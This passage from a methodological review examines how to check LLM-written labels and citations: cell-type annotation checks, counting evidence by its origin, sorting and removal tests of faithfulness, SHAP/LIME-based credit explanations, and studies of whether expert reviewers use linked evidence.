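*Objectively Evaluating the Reliability of Cell Type Annotation Using LLM-Based Strategies* applies the rule to labels from LICT and from human experts. The two sets of labels did about equally well on blood cells and stomach cancer samples, where the cell types differ clearly. The cells in the other two datasets are more alike. Where the labels disagreed on human embryo cells, 50% of LICT's labels passed, compared with 21.3% of the experts'. For fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, 42.9% of LICT's labels passed and none of the experts' did.

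The developers conclude that the LLM labels were more reliable in these cases, but the rule can't establish that. It favours broad labels over narrow ones. Genes that mark a cell subtype may be active in fewer cells or at levels too low to measure reliably, so an expert's precise label could fail while a vaguer one passes. *Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that subtypes were much harder to label than broad cell types across 20 methods. The rule also relies on GPT-4 to supply the expected genes, and GPT-4 may be wrong about unusual cells.

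The rule also ignores the other clusters, so a gene that is active in nearly every cell counts as evidence. Suppose each of the 15 genes has a one-in-five chance of being active in most of a cluster's cells, whatever their type. If the genes varied independently, a random label would pass 35% of the time. With a one-in-ten chance, it would pass about 6% of the time. A team can measure the actual pass rate by giving clusters wrong labels and counting how many pass.

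A stricter rule would require each cited gene to be a recognised marker for that cell type in that tissue, and to be more active in the cluster than in the most similar clusters. It should also require a check for markers of rival cell types. *GPTBioInsightor* partly does this with a score that adds points for matching markers and deducts points for conflicting signals.

*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checks labels against existing knowledge instead of new measurements. The tool names the process that a set of genes has in common. GPT-4 proposes a name with an explanation and turns both into separate claims, for instance that six listed genes take part in a signalling pathway. The tool looks up the genes in up to 18 biological databases and rates each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted. GPT-4 then revises the name and the explanation. When testing the tool, the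 researchers blocked databases that contained the correct names.

The tool produced 15,903 claims for 1,106 gene sets. It rated 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and gave no clear verdict on most of the rest. People reviewed 132 claims from ten gene sets and agreed with 122 of the verdicts (92%). They judged whether each verdict followed from the evidence the tool had retrieved, so this check would not reveal evidence the tool failed to find. The error analysis did find such cases, in which the tool rejected a correct name because its databases didn't cover the process. The tool also accepted some wrong names after consulting an unsuitable database.

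The checks improved the names only slightly. On the largest dataset, average similarity to the official name rose from 0.689 with GPT-4 alone to 0.705. In *scGPA*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similarly small gain for a tool that predicts which genes become more or less active when another gene is silenced. In a test with 20 silenced genes, adding evidence verification raised the share of correct predictions from 19.0% to 19.5%. They think the main benefits of this step and the LLM revision that follows are better ranking of candidates, traceability and easier interpretation.

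A name can also be correct for some genes in a set but describe the whole set badly. GeneAgent named one set of 49 mouse genes "Cytosolic ribosome", but the name covered only 13 of them. It left out genes for the ribosomes inside mitochondria, and the expected name was "Ribosome". The record should therefore include the share of the set that the evidence covers.

LICT and GeneAgent test different parts of the argument for a label, and a cell-type label needs both checks. A database can confirm that a gene is typical of T cells, but the measurements are needed to show that the gene is active in the new cluster. Those measurements alone don't show which cell type the gene indicates.

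### Why more citations need not mean more evidence

Several citations may come from one study or measurement, just as the five "abscisic" terms all named one plant hormone. Krishna and colleagues tested whether models account for this. One claim they used was that erenumab, a migraine drug, reduces the frequency of migraines. They started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE as evidence, then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

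The models did two tasks in separate calls. In one, the model received both additional reports and had to identify the one from an independent trial. In the other, it received one additional report, weighed all the evidence and stated whether that report was independent corroboration.

When asked directly, GPT-5.5 recognised that two reports shared a trial and identified the independent trial in all ten calls for each of three medical topics. But when it weighed the evidence, it counted the second report from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five calls.

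When instructed to group reports by trial, GPT-5.5 went from making the error in four out of five calls to making it in none on each of two further topics, and it still credited the trial that was independent. Results for smaller models were mixed, partly because many of their answers failed the format checks. Five topics are too few to estimate how often the error occurs, and repeating a call with the same input only tests whether the answer is stable. But the error is easy to miss because each report is real and supports the claim.

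Patient records have the same problem. Suppose a triage note, a nurse's note and a doctor's summary all give the temperature of 38.6 from the sepsis example. A model can cite all three with exact quotations. Treating them as independent would give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and raise the probability of sepsis from 10% to 47%. Since they all report one measurement, it should rise only to 18%.

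Features that overlap without being copies are harder to count. If n equally informative features have an average correlation of r with each other, a rough guide to how many independent features they are worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five features with an average correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The formula behind this estimate comes from averaging noisy measurements, so it is only approximate for other kinds of evidence.

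The simplest fix is to add an origin to each evidence link, such as a trial's registration number or the identifier of the original measurement. Code can then group the links by origin and display, for example, "three reports, one trial". The later reports should stay in the record because they may add information, such as results from longer follow-up. If a codebook entry requires two independent pieces of evidence, the validator should count origins instead of links.

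## Testing labels on unseen cases and cited features by removal

Even when experts agree that the evidence supports a label, they don't know whether the label fits cases the model hadn't seen, or whether the model used the cited evidence at all (faithfulness). A team can test fit by having someone sort unseen cases using only the label, and faithfulness by removing the cited feature and running the model again.

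### Sorting cases by the label alone

For a sorting test, the team sets some items aside before the model writes the label. The team then mixes members of the labelled group with other items, hides which are which, and asks a judge to pick out the members. The judge, who can be a person or another LLM, sees the label and its definition but not the cited evidence.

This test suits the names given to learned features, such as those *Glyph* gets from a sparse autoencoder. A medical AI model turns each scan or report into an embedding, a list of numbers that each reflect a mixture of many findings. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. This restriction encourages each feature to respond to one recognisable thing, such as fluid in the abdomen. The strength of the response is called the feature's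 activation.

Glyph learned 4,285 features from the abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results of 14,652 patients. Its developers kept the 397 that predicted at least one later disease and used an automated method to name them. They report that the names also remained valid for patients from other sites.

Suppose a judge receives the name "ascites" (fluid in the abdomen) and 40 shuffled patient records. The feature activates strongly on 20 of them and weakly or not at all on the rest. If the judge must pick 20 records, guessing gets 10 right on average, and the probability of getting exactly k right is

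C(20, k) × C(20, 20 − k) / C(40, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding this up for k = 14 to 20 gives about 1.3%, so a judge who gets 14 right probably wasn't guessing. But if a team tested 397 worthless names this way, about five would still reach 14. A score of 14 also means that 6 of the 20 chosen records are wrong, so a name can beat chance and still be a poor guide.

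Asking the judge for a yes or no on each record is often better than asking for exactly 20 picks, which can't show that a name is too broad. With yes-or-no answers, a broad name like "abnormal abdomen" produces many false positives. The test should also include records with moderate activation, because a name that fits the strongest examples may not fit the rest.

A feature can predict disease reliably even if its name is wrong. One Glyph feature, named for liver cirrhosis and varices (swollen veins), predicted later liver cancer in all four groups of patients. Each standard deviation increase in its activation was associated with 1.64 to 2.55 times the odds of liver cancer. These figures would be the same under any other name, so checking whether the name is right requires a test that uses it.

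### Choosing the other cases

How hard a sorting test is depends mostly on which items from outside the group it includes. In the invented example, the cluster has four low-income households, and of the other twelve households, four have low incomes and eight have high incomes. If the test compares the cluster with only the eight high-income households, a judge looking for "thrifty" customers would pick the low spenders and sort every household correctly. The other four low-income households spend about as much as the cluster, so if the test used only those, the judge could do no better than guess, which would show that "thrifty" doesn't distinguish the cluster from other low-income households.

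Glyph's developers suggest a similar refinement, comparing cases that have a feature with clinically similar cases that don't. Many patients with cirrhosis also have ascites, so the name "cirrhosis" might separate ascites records from random ones well. It would do much worse if every record came from a patient with cirrhosis. Some Glyph features also needed a combination of findings to describe them. For these, the team should test each finding separately, because one may account for all of the name's accuracy.

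Random comparison cases are still useful for checking that a label works at all. A team can reasonably run both versions and report the scores separately, since an average would depend on how many cases of each kind it included.

### What to compare the score with

*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* reports a test with 64 text clusters in which the judge was right 56% of the time. The LLM that wrote each label had seen texts from the middle of the cluster and from neighbouring clusters, which should help it name what separates the cluster from its neighbours.

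The 1.6% expected from guessing is a low baseline. If a tenth of the test texts came from one cluster, a judge who always chose that cluster would score 10%. The test should also include an upper comparison, in which the judge sorts the same texts using a few example texts from each cluster instead of the labels. If the judge still scored about 56%, the clusters would probably overlap, and rewriting the labels wouldn't help much. If the judge scored 80%, the labels would be leaving out information that the examples contain.

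When a test measures similarity instead of counting correct choices, even the score for a useless label is hard to guess. Khan, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Keywords Generation Using LLMs in a High-Volume Data Virtualization Service*, describe a system that writes 6 to 10 search keywords for each dataset. They compare the generated keywords with the true ones using embeddings:

P = the average, over generated keywords, of the similarity to the closest true keyword

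R = the average, over true keywords, of the similarity to the closest generated keyword

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P falls when the model adds irrelevant keywords, and R falls when it misses a topic. But one keyword can be the closest match for several others, so a vague keyword can be counted repeatedly.

Suppose a dataset of noisy speech has the true keywords "speech denoising" and "audio", and a model generates "machine learning" and "signal data". Here are some invented similarities.

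| | Speech denoising | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Signal data | 0.5 | 0.6 |

P is (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.50, R is (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55, and F1 is 0.52. The two generated keywords are vague, so they could score nearly as well on datasets they don't describe. If they scored 0.48 against the true keywords for a medical scan dataset, only 0.04 of the 0.52 would be specific to the speech data. Every similarity score therefore needs a baseline that compares the same generated keywords with other datasets' true keywords.

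The choice of datasets for the baseline also matters. Khan and colleagues point out that a researcher can create tens or even hundreds of noisy speech datasets in a day by mixing clean speech with different noises. The keywords "speech" and "noise" would easily beat a baseline from medical scans but wouldn't help anyone find a particular speech dataset.

The same idea works for sorting tests. The team gives the judge the same 40 records with the name of a different feature. If the judge sorts 15 of the ascites records correctly using "cirrhosis" and 16 using "ascites", the correct name adds very little.

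Some tests have the judge predict how strongly a feature activates instead of whether it does. In the best-known one, reviewed by Feldhus and Kopf (2025) in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, an LLM reads a description and predicts the activation on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. An early study tested descriptions of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL this way, and only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. Feldhus and Kopf caution that even a high score may come from the judging LLM's skill at matching patterns. Giving the same judge wrong descriptions would show how much of the score depends on having the right one.

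### Removing the cited feature

A faithfulness test changes the model's input instead of hiding the evidence from a judge. The steps are:

1. Run the model several times on the unchanged item and record the label it gives.
2. Remove the cited feature and run the model again the same number of times.
3. Put the cited feature back, remove an uncited feature of a similar kind and length, and repeat.
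4. Compare the two changes.

The simplest score is how often the label changes. A more sensitive one uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted labels. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* uses the margin between one diagnosis and its closest competitor:

margin = log probability of the label − log probability of the strongest other label

If the cited feature mattered more than the uncited one, removing it should reduce the margin more. The difference between the two reductions is

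score = margin without the uncited feature − margin without the cited feature

Suppose a model labels a patient "sepsis" with a margin of 2.0 and cites a temperature of 38.6. The margin falls to 0.5 when the temperature is removed, and to 1.8 when an uncited note about knee pain is removed instead. The score is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. If the margin uses natural logarithms, the odds of "sepsis" over its closest competitor are about 3.7 times as high without the knee pain note as without the temperature.

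Knee pain is an easy comparison because it has little to do with sepsis. If the record has eight findings, it is better to remove each in turn and see where the cited one ranks by its effect on the label. A model that cited findings at random would cite the most influential one about one time in eight, so the share of labels that cite it needs to be well above 12.5%.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
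|---|---|---|
| Only removing the cited feature changes the label | The model used the cited feature | Check that the feature supports the label |
| Only removing an uncited feature changes it | The citation leaves out important evidence | Review the label with that evidence shown |
| Removing either one changes it | The model used both, or any edit disturbs it | Rerun the unchanged item and try a gentler edit |
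| Removing neither one changes it | Other features carry the same information, or the model didn't need the data | Remove related features together, then all of them |

The codebook can also interfere with the test. If the entry for "thrifty" includes a rule to give no label when income is missing, removing income will always remove the label because the model is following the rule. The test then can't show whether the level of income mattered, so changing the income figure is better than deleting it.

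### Why removing one feature can mislead

Correlated features can make a faithful citation look unfaithful. Suppose a nurse's note and a doctor's summary both record a temperature of 38.6. The margin for "sepsis" is 2.2 with both in the prompt, 2.0 with only one, and −1.0 with neither. Removing either one lowers the margin by only 0.2, although the label depends on the temperature. If each evidence link records the measurement's origin, code can find every copy of the measurement and remove them together.

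The medical audit looks for such cases by measuring how far two findings have a joint effect beyond their separate ones. For findings A and B, this is

interaction = margin with both − margin with A only − margin with B only + margin with neither

For the two temperature notes, the formula gives 2.2 − 2.0 − 2.0 − 1.0 = −2.8. The negative result means that the notes largely repeat each other. The formula also applies to groups of three or more.

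The audit applied this to five small open-weight models with up to eight findings per patient. Eight findings have 256 possible combinations, of which 93 are enough to study groups of up to three. Medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects and found 11 in which a model had used evidence invalidly. For example, "no recent travel" increased a model's support for a diagnosis of asthma attack. Examining findings one at a time detected none of the 11, and examining pairs detected four. Examining groups of three detected all 11, but the reviewed cases came from that search, so this doesn't show that groups of three are enough.

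Random variation between runs can look like an effect of the removal. If a model gives a label in 9 of 10 runs on the full record and in 7 of 10 after a removal, the removal may have had no effect, because chance alone would produce a drop that large about 29% of the time. More runs or a score based on probabilities would help distinguish a real effect from chance.

Edited inputs may also be unnatural. If a record has no temperature, for example, the model may react to the gap. When the audit's researchers replaced hidden findings with "not specified" instead of deleting them, the number of suspicious effects fell for every model. For OpenBioLLM it fell from 0.61 to 0.14 per patient, but for Qwen only from 2.38 to 2.17. So some of the effects were reactions to the deletion itself. The researchers also changed the wording of the prompt and the order of the diagnoses. Of 300 suspicious effects,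 120 remained after all these checks, and the share that people confirmed as failures rose from 55% to 80%.

Removing a negative finding such as "no chest pain" leaves a record that doesn't mention chest pain, which doesn't imply that the patient has it. To test the opposite finding, the team has to write "chest pain" in its place and check that the rest of the record still makes sense.

Removing a feature can change how strongly a model prefers a label without changing the label, so counting only changed labels can miss large effects. When the researchers removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, Qwen's margin for that diagnosis fell by 9.50, but the diagnosis still ranked first. BioMistral's margin fell by only 6.13, but a different diagnosis then ranked first.

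Removing information can also raise the margin for a label. In one case of groin hernia, removing information about the skin raised the margin for hernia by 2.25. If the model had cited a skin finding as support for "hernia", that finding would have influenced the model, but against the label.

The models in this audit returned only a letter for the chosen diagnosis, so the audit shows which findings influenced them, but not whether they would have cited those findings if asked.

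### Flipping the results of cancer trials

Flipping the evidence gives a clearer prediction than removing it. A model that uses the evidence should flip its label, while one that answers from memory should keep it.

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) ran this test on 250 randomised cancer trials, using the same three models as the cancer-trial quotation study. The models had to classify each trial as positive if it met its main goal and negative otherwise. The researchers then edited the abstracts to reverse the reported outcome, changing as little else as possible.

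| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title only | 79–88% |
| Digital object identifier (DOI) only | 63–67% |
| Title and abstract with the outcome reversed | 96–99% |
| The same, with the original DOI | 95–99% |

In the last two rows, an answer counts as correct if it matches the reversed outcome. A model that answered from memorized real results instead of the abstracts would have scored close to zero in these rows, so the models were using the text.

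The second row shows why accuracy alone couldn't have established this. Models can often get the label from the title, either because it hints at the result or because they recognise the trial. A DOI, the code that identifies a paper, carries almost no information about the outcome. Always answering "positive" would have been right 58.4% of the time, and when models were given the DOI, the confidence intervals for two of the three included that figure. GPT-5.2 did better, at 67%, but Windisch notes that DOIs may reveal the journal or the year, so it didn't necessarily remember the trials.

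The researchers had to edit both the results and the conclusions of every abstract, since both reported the outcome. Suppose a model cites the results sentence for "positive" and a team deletes only that sentence. The conclusion would still give the outcome, so the label would probably stay the same and the citation would look unfaithful. The experiment shows that the models relied on the reported outcome, but not which sentence they took it from.

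It was also a fairly easy case for a model, because the abstracts usually stated the outcome directly and the edits plainly contradicted the original result. Models may rely more on memory when the evidence is subtler. The edits may also have left odd phrasing that gave the models a clue, and nobody tested whether readers could spot the edited abstracts.

Flipping works for tables too. A team could change Cluster 2's mean spending from 99 to 1,385, the figure for Cluster 1, and see whether the model still writes "thrifty". The team would also have to change the spending on wine, fish and meat, or the table would contradict itself.

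### Citing an attribution score

Sometimes the label describes another model's prediction, as when an LLM explains why a credit model rated an applicant "high risk". The evidence may then be an attribution score, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the prediction. SHAP and LIME are two common ways to calculate these scores.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) adds the features in different orders and averages how much the prediction changes when each one is added. Suppose a credit model predicts a 20% chance of default with no information about an applicant, 50% with only the loan size, 30% with only the income, and 70% with both. Loan size adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is 35 points. Income adds 10 or 20 points, so its score is 15. Together they account for the full rise from 20% to 70%.

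LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the credit model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the LIME scores.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* examines a system that uses both SHAP and LIME to explain a credit model. The model combines five smaller models trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The system rescales the SHAP and LIME scores, averages them, and passes the top four features to Phi-2, a small language model, which writes the explanation. On average, these four features carry 72.3% of the total attribution for an applicant. An explanation that relies only on them can't account for the rest, which is spread across the other thirteen features.

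Across all applicants, SHAP and LIME share eight of their top ten features but don't agree well on the order. The study measures this with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The reported τ of 0.43 for eight features means that LIME and SHAP put 20 of the 28 feature pairs in the same order and 8 in the opposite order. This agreement is weak enough to be chance (p = 0.18). The two methods share only one of their top three features, and LIME ranks home ownership first while SHAP ranks it eleventh. A label limited to one citation could therefore cite a different reason depending on the method, even though the credit model is the same.

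The study describes the direction of the income scores as close to a coin flip, because the more common direction appears for only 53% of applicants. This does not by itself show that the scores are unstable, since a perfectly consistent effect could also produce a split near half and half. A SHAP score is relative to an average prediction, so if higher income always reduced risk, people with high incomes would have negative scores and people with low incomes would have positive ones. A better test of stability would be to recalculate the same applicant's score several times and see whether its direction changes.

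### A wrong explanation from the right scores

The study checks one generated explanation in detail. A 34-year-old who earned $92,000 and rented a home asked to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The credit model gave a 94% chance of default.

| Feature | Attribution score | In the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.33, raises risk | Not mentioned |
| Purpose of the loan | −0.07, lowers risk | Raises risk |
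| Income | −0.06, lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.01, lowers risk | Raises risk |

The explanation reads well and correctly describes the risk as high, but it reverses the direction of three features and omits the most important one. The prompt had stated whether each of the top four features increased or decreased the risk. It also included the applicant's full profile, which may be where the explanation got age, a feature outside the top four.

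This is a single case, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Phi-2 is also very small by current standards, and a larger model may well copy the directions correctly. But the case shows that a model can give an incorrect explanation even when it is given the right scores and told to use them.

The study proposes three checks: every named feature must be among those supplied, its direction must match its score, and the explanation must include the strongest feature. The validator described earlier covers most of the first two for tags. The third is worth adding whenever a tag cites attribution scores, because it prevents the model from citing a minor factor and omitting the main one.

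*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs can describe how features affect their own predictions. Four small open-weight models estimated the chance of bankruptcy, loan repayment or an expired licence from tables of figures. The researchers calculated SHAP scores for these estimates and, in separate prompts, asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The answers matched the direction of the SHAP scores 25% to 57% of the time on average, depending on the model and prompt. Guessing among the three options would give 33%.

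The questions were about features in general, and the models were weak at the prediction tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would explain a specific label. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the feature names. A team can test this by replacing column names such as "profit" with neutral codes. If the explanations change while the predictions stay the same, the names probably influenced the explanations.

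### What the label inherits

A label that cites an attribution score has the same limits as the score. The score describes how the credit model behaves, so "high risk because of loan size" means that loan size raised the predicted risk. It doesn't show that smaller loans would prevent defaults, or that the prediction is right.

Related features also split importance between them, which can mislead. In the credit study, an applicant's record of past default ranks sixteenth of seventeen features, while the loan's grade ranks second. But lenders partly base the grade on past defaults. An explanation that mentions the grade but not the default is accurate about the credit model, but it may not give the applicant the reason that matters most.

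The record should therefore name the attribution method, the comparison group behind the score, and the feature's share of the total. If SHAP and LIME disagree about the top feature, an unranked list of the features they agree on is safer.

A faithfulness test must also target the right model. Removing income from the LLM's prompt shows whether the LLM used income when it wrote the explanation. The team has to change income in the credit model's input to learn whether income affected the loan decision. An explanation can pass the first test and fail the second if the attribution scores were poor.

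### When a label can stand without faithfulness

A failed faithfulness test matters most to people who use the label to understand or control a model, such as the auditor of the bank's "high risk" tags. It also matters to an applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan, because the applicant wants the actual reason, even if a different one would also have justified refusal.

A label that only describes the data, such as "low spending", can be kept after a failed test, provided someone has checked the evidence and the comparison.

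Faithfulness matters when experts check only a sample of labels and trust the rest. Suppose they check 100 labels for well-known cancer trials and find them all supported. If the model remembered those trials, its success shows little about how it will label new ones. The sample should include trials published after the model's training ended, so the model can't rely on remembering their results.

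## What experts do with the evidence they are shown

Evidence links can reduce errors only if reviewers use them. Researchers have observed reviewers opening the linked row and rejecting a label it doesn't support, but also approving a label without reading further once they notice it has a link. Which of these happens seems to depend a good deal on how much work the check takes.

### When reviewers used the evidence

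*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Hennigen et al., 2023) reports a user study of SymGen, which lets readers see which table cell each figure in a text came from. People checked text about 20% faster with these references than without them, and most found the checking easier.

This saving is useful but limited, because it applies to matching figures against a table, which an automated validator can do. The model can also cite the wrong field, and a reader who sees a highlighted cell may not ask whether it was the right one, so faster review is an improvement only if reviewers don't miss more errors.

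*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with an LLM's help. Explanations made people more likely to follow the LLM whether it was right or wrong. When the LLM was wrong, people followed it less often if it gave sources. The participants weren't experts reviewing labels in their own field, but the result is a good reason to test links to evidence separately from written rationales.

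In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) observed six food-science researchers using a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "oat bran contains linoleic acid". Software had extracted the facts from over 155,000 papers, and the system could show the sentence each fact came from. One researcher doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source, and found that scientists had injected curcumin into blueberries for an experiment. The software had probably mistaken a treatment for a natural ingredient. A validator would have accepted this citation because the fact and its source were both stored.

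The same researcher noticed that a question about heart disease returned very few foods. The system had looked up "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. After the researcher changed the term to "heart diseases", the system found more evidence.

In both cases, the researcher already knew enough to suspect a problem, and the evidence helped locate it. Lee and colleagues point out that this can't happen when the system hasn't retrieved a relevant fact and the user doesn't know it either. For example, a reviewer who sees "thrifty, mean spending 99" and doesn't think of income has no reason to investigate, unless the record also shows income.

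### When reviewers relied on the answer

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Lee and colleagues saw signs of it in an earlier study with a simpler system and five graduate students, two in food science and three in computer science. The system showed an answer next to a table of the names it had looked up and a table of the facts it had retrieved.

The researchers had deliberately introduced errors. The software sometimes looked up the wrong food or disease, reversed the meanings of positive and negative correlations in its prompts, and matched answers to the wrong sub-questions. The students knew the answers might contain errors.

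The students generally read the answer first and then searched the tables for a match. One decided the answer looked right after checking "a couple of strings of information". Another skipped the check when the answer was what they expected. Students also assumed repeated names and rows near the top were more important, although neither the repetition nor the order meant anything.

Searching for matching words can't catch a reversed relationship, because a table containing the same food, chemical and disease could accompany both "raises the risk of gout" and "lowers the risk of gout". The study doesn't show how many errors the students missed, because the software introduced errors at random and their number varied from task to task.

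Experts can over-rely on evidence too. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were much more likely to give up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which knowledge-graph specialists trusted wrong LLM answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations.

One response is to show the evidence before the answer. The system the six researchers used showed a short summary of the evidence, and the answer appeared only after they ticked a box. One researcher said they had looked for answers in the graph before ticking the box. Another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. An LLM writes the summary, so it may also omit or distort evidence, and the reader may accept it without checking.

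The study of the six researchers had no planted errors and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the new order reduces over-reliance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a controlled test with planted errors. Such a test would be easy to set up for short labels: reviewers would see the cited features first, write down what they think the features mean, and then see the label.

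### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Two papers from 2023 offer a reason for these mixed results. Before then, experiments had often found that adding explanations did not reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of checking. They ran five experiments in which 731 people in total solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money a correct answer earned.

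*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI draws a route through a large maze, a person can check whether the line crosses a wall much faster than they could find a route. But a doctor who is given a list of the features that influenced a medical prediction usually still has to work out the diagnosis.

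Both papers predate most research on LLM citations, but the later results largely fit their account. Reading one sentence settled the question about blueberries. The five students would have had to trace a path from food to chemical to disease across many table rows, so they looked for matching words instead.

The same reasoning suggests which labels will benefit most from links.

| Label | Work without the link | Work with the link | Likely benefit |
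|---|---|---|---|
| "Low spending" for 500 households | Compute the averages | Compare two figures | Large |
| "Metastatic" for a trial abstract | Read the abstract | Find the quotation and read around it | Small |
| "Thrifty", citing only spending | Compute spending by income band | Compute spending by income band | None until the record includes the comparison |

In the last row, adding one figure to the record would do more for the reviewer than adding three more citations about spending.

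An easy check must also be one that a wrong label would fail. The physicians in the dermatology study had to rate every source, and many still followed a wrong answer that seemed to have support. If the evidence for a wrong label looks as good as the evidence for a right one, making the evidence easier to open will only make the reviewer more confident.

The experiment with money suggests that working conditions matter too. A bank that pays reviewers per label, or expects 500 labels a day, gives them a reason to skip the links. It could pay by the hour instead and set aside time for opening sources.

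### Four clinicians and a set of short names

Studies with domain experts usually ask them to rate outputs, which takes less work than measuring the errors they catch. These studies also tend to be small. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2026) mentions one evaluation in which seven physicians annotated only 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses, and another with four weeks of interviews with 11 astronomers.

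*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), by Yeo, Kang and colleagues, is the study most closely related to short labels. They extracted learned features from models that use the first 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave each feature a name of two to six words, such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (oliguria is low urine output).

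Four clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of these names from 1 to 5. They saw the same evidence as the LLM, including the three main variables for each feature and records from up to ten example patients. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, where 4 meant "mostly accurate, minor issues".

The clinicians disagreed about which names were bad, which the averages don't show. Six names received a rating of 2, meaning "partially related but misleading", from at least one clinician. There were only eight such ratings, so at least four of the six names received a 2 from just one of the four clinicians. One clinician gave five of the eight ratings and another gave none. A hospital that had asked only the latter would have concluded that none of the names was misleading.

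A common problem was a name that gave a specific cause, such as "Cardiogenic Shock" (shock caused by the heart), when the variables couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock. This is the same mistake as inferring "thrifty" from low spending. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the evidence was impossible to check. One feature, "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability", gave weight to a blood test that none of the example patients shown had received.

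The clinicians had the evidence on screen when they gave the low ratings. But the researchers didn't have anyone rate the names without it, so it is unclear whether the evidence helped. They also didn't include any deliberately wrong names, so the study can't show how many errors the clinicians would have missed.

### Why the same clinicians could agree overall but not on each case

The four clinicians also compared two LLM-written explanations of the predicted risk of death for each of 50 patients. One drew on five named features, and the other on 75 individual measurements ranked by an attribution method. The clinicians judged which explanation better identified clinical concepts, which would be more useful for deciding what to do next, and which more faithfully described the analysis behind it. They made the first two judgements without knowing which method each explanation was based on.

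| Question | Majority preferred named features | Majority preferred measurements | Tie | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Usefulness | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

These kappas are close to chance agreement, which can happen even when the totals are lopsided. If each clinician preferred the named features for a random four-fifths of patients, those features would win easily overall, but one clinician's choice for a given patient wouldn't help predict another's. So the 39 wins show that the clinicians shared a general preference for one style of explanation, but not that they could tell a good explanation of a particular patient from a bad one.

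Yeo and colleagues attribute much of the low agreement to different habits with ties. One clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie for faithfulness, while another never chose a tie. On clinical concepts, when two clinicians both picked a winner, they picked the same one in 68% of comparisons. But they would have agreed in about 64% of comparisons by chance, given how often each favoured the named features. This rough calculation from the published totals suggests that ties explain only part of the disagreement.

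The wording of the names probably accounts for much of the preference. An LLM judge also compared the explanations for clinical concepts and preferred the named features by 33 to 15. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions but kept the variables and values, the score was 24 to 23. When they instead had an LLM summarise the individual measurements as concepts, the judge preferred the measurements by 39 to 11. The judge clearly responded to how the LLM had phrased the evidence, but it is weak evidence about clinicians because its verdicts on individual patients matched theirs no better than chance.

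### Why a clear explanation can hide an error

In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) asked three medical specialists to rate the clarity and clinical usefulness of explanations of why a patient with kidney stones was likely to have a long hospital stay. An LLM wrote one version from the patient's discharge note and the other from the note plus a list of keywords extracted from it. The specialists didn't know which version they were reading.

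| | Note only | Note and keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 2.73 | 3.11 |
| Specialist 2 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Specialist 3 | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| Average | 2.58 | 3.15 |

Most of the improvement comes from Specialist 2, without whom the averages would be 3.09 and 3.22. The figures also don't quite match the study's description of ten explanations of each kind, because ten whole-number scores can't average 2.73. All six means fit 11 scores for the first version and 9 for the second, so one explanation may have ended up in the wrong column.

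Even a large and reliable difference in these ratings wouldn't show that the specialists caught more errors. Miok and colleagues say they generated the explanations for patients whose long stays the model had predicted correctly, so the specialists probably saw no wrong predictions. Another LLM also condensed the explanations into bullet points before the specialists read them, and this may have removed mistakes or added new ones.

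A clearer explanation can even make an expert less likely to notice an error. Suppose a model wrongly labels a patient "sepsis". One explanation is muddled, and the other clearly lists a fever, a fast pulse and a recent infection. A doctor would reasonably rate the second as clearer, but may also be more likely to accept the wrong label after reading it.

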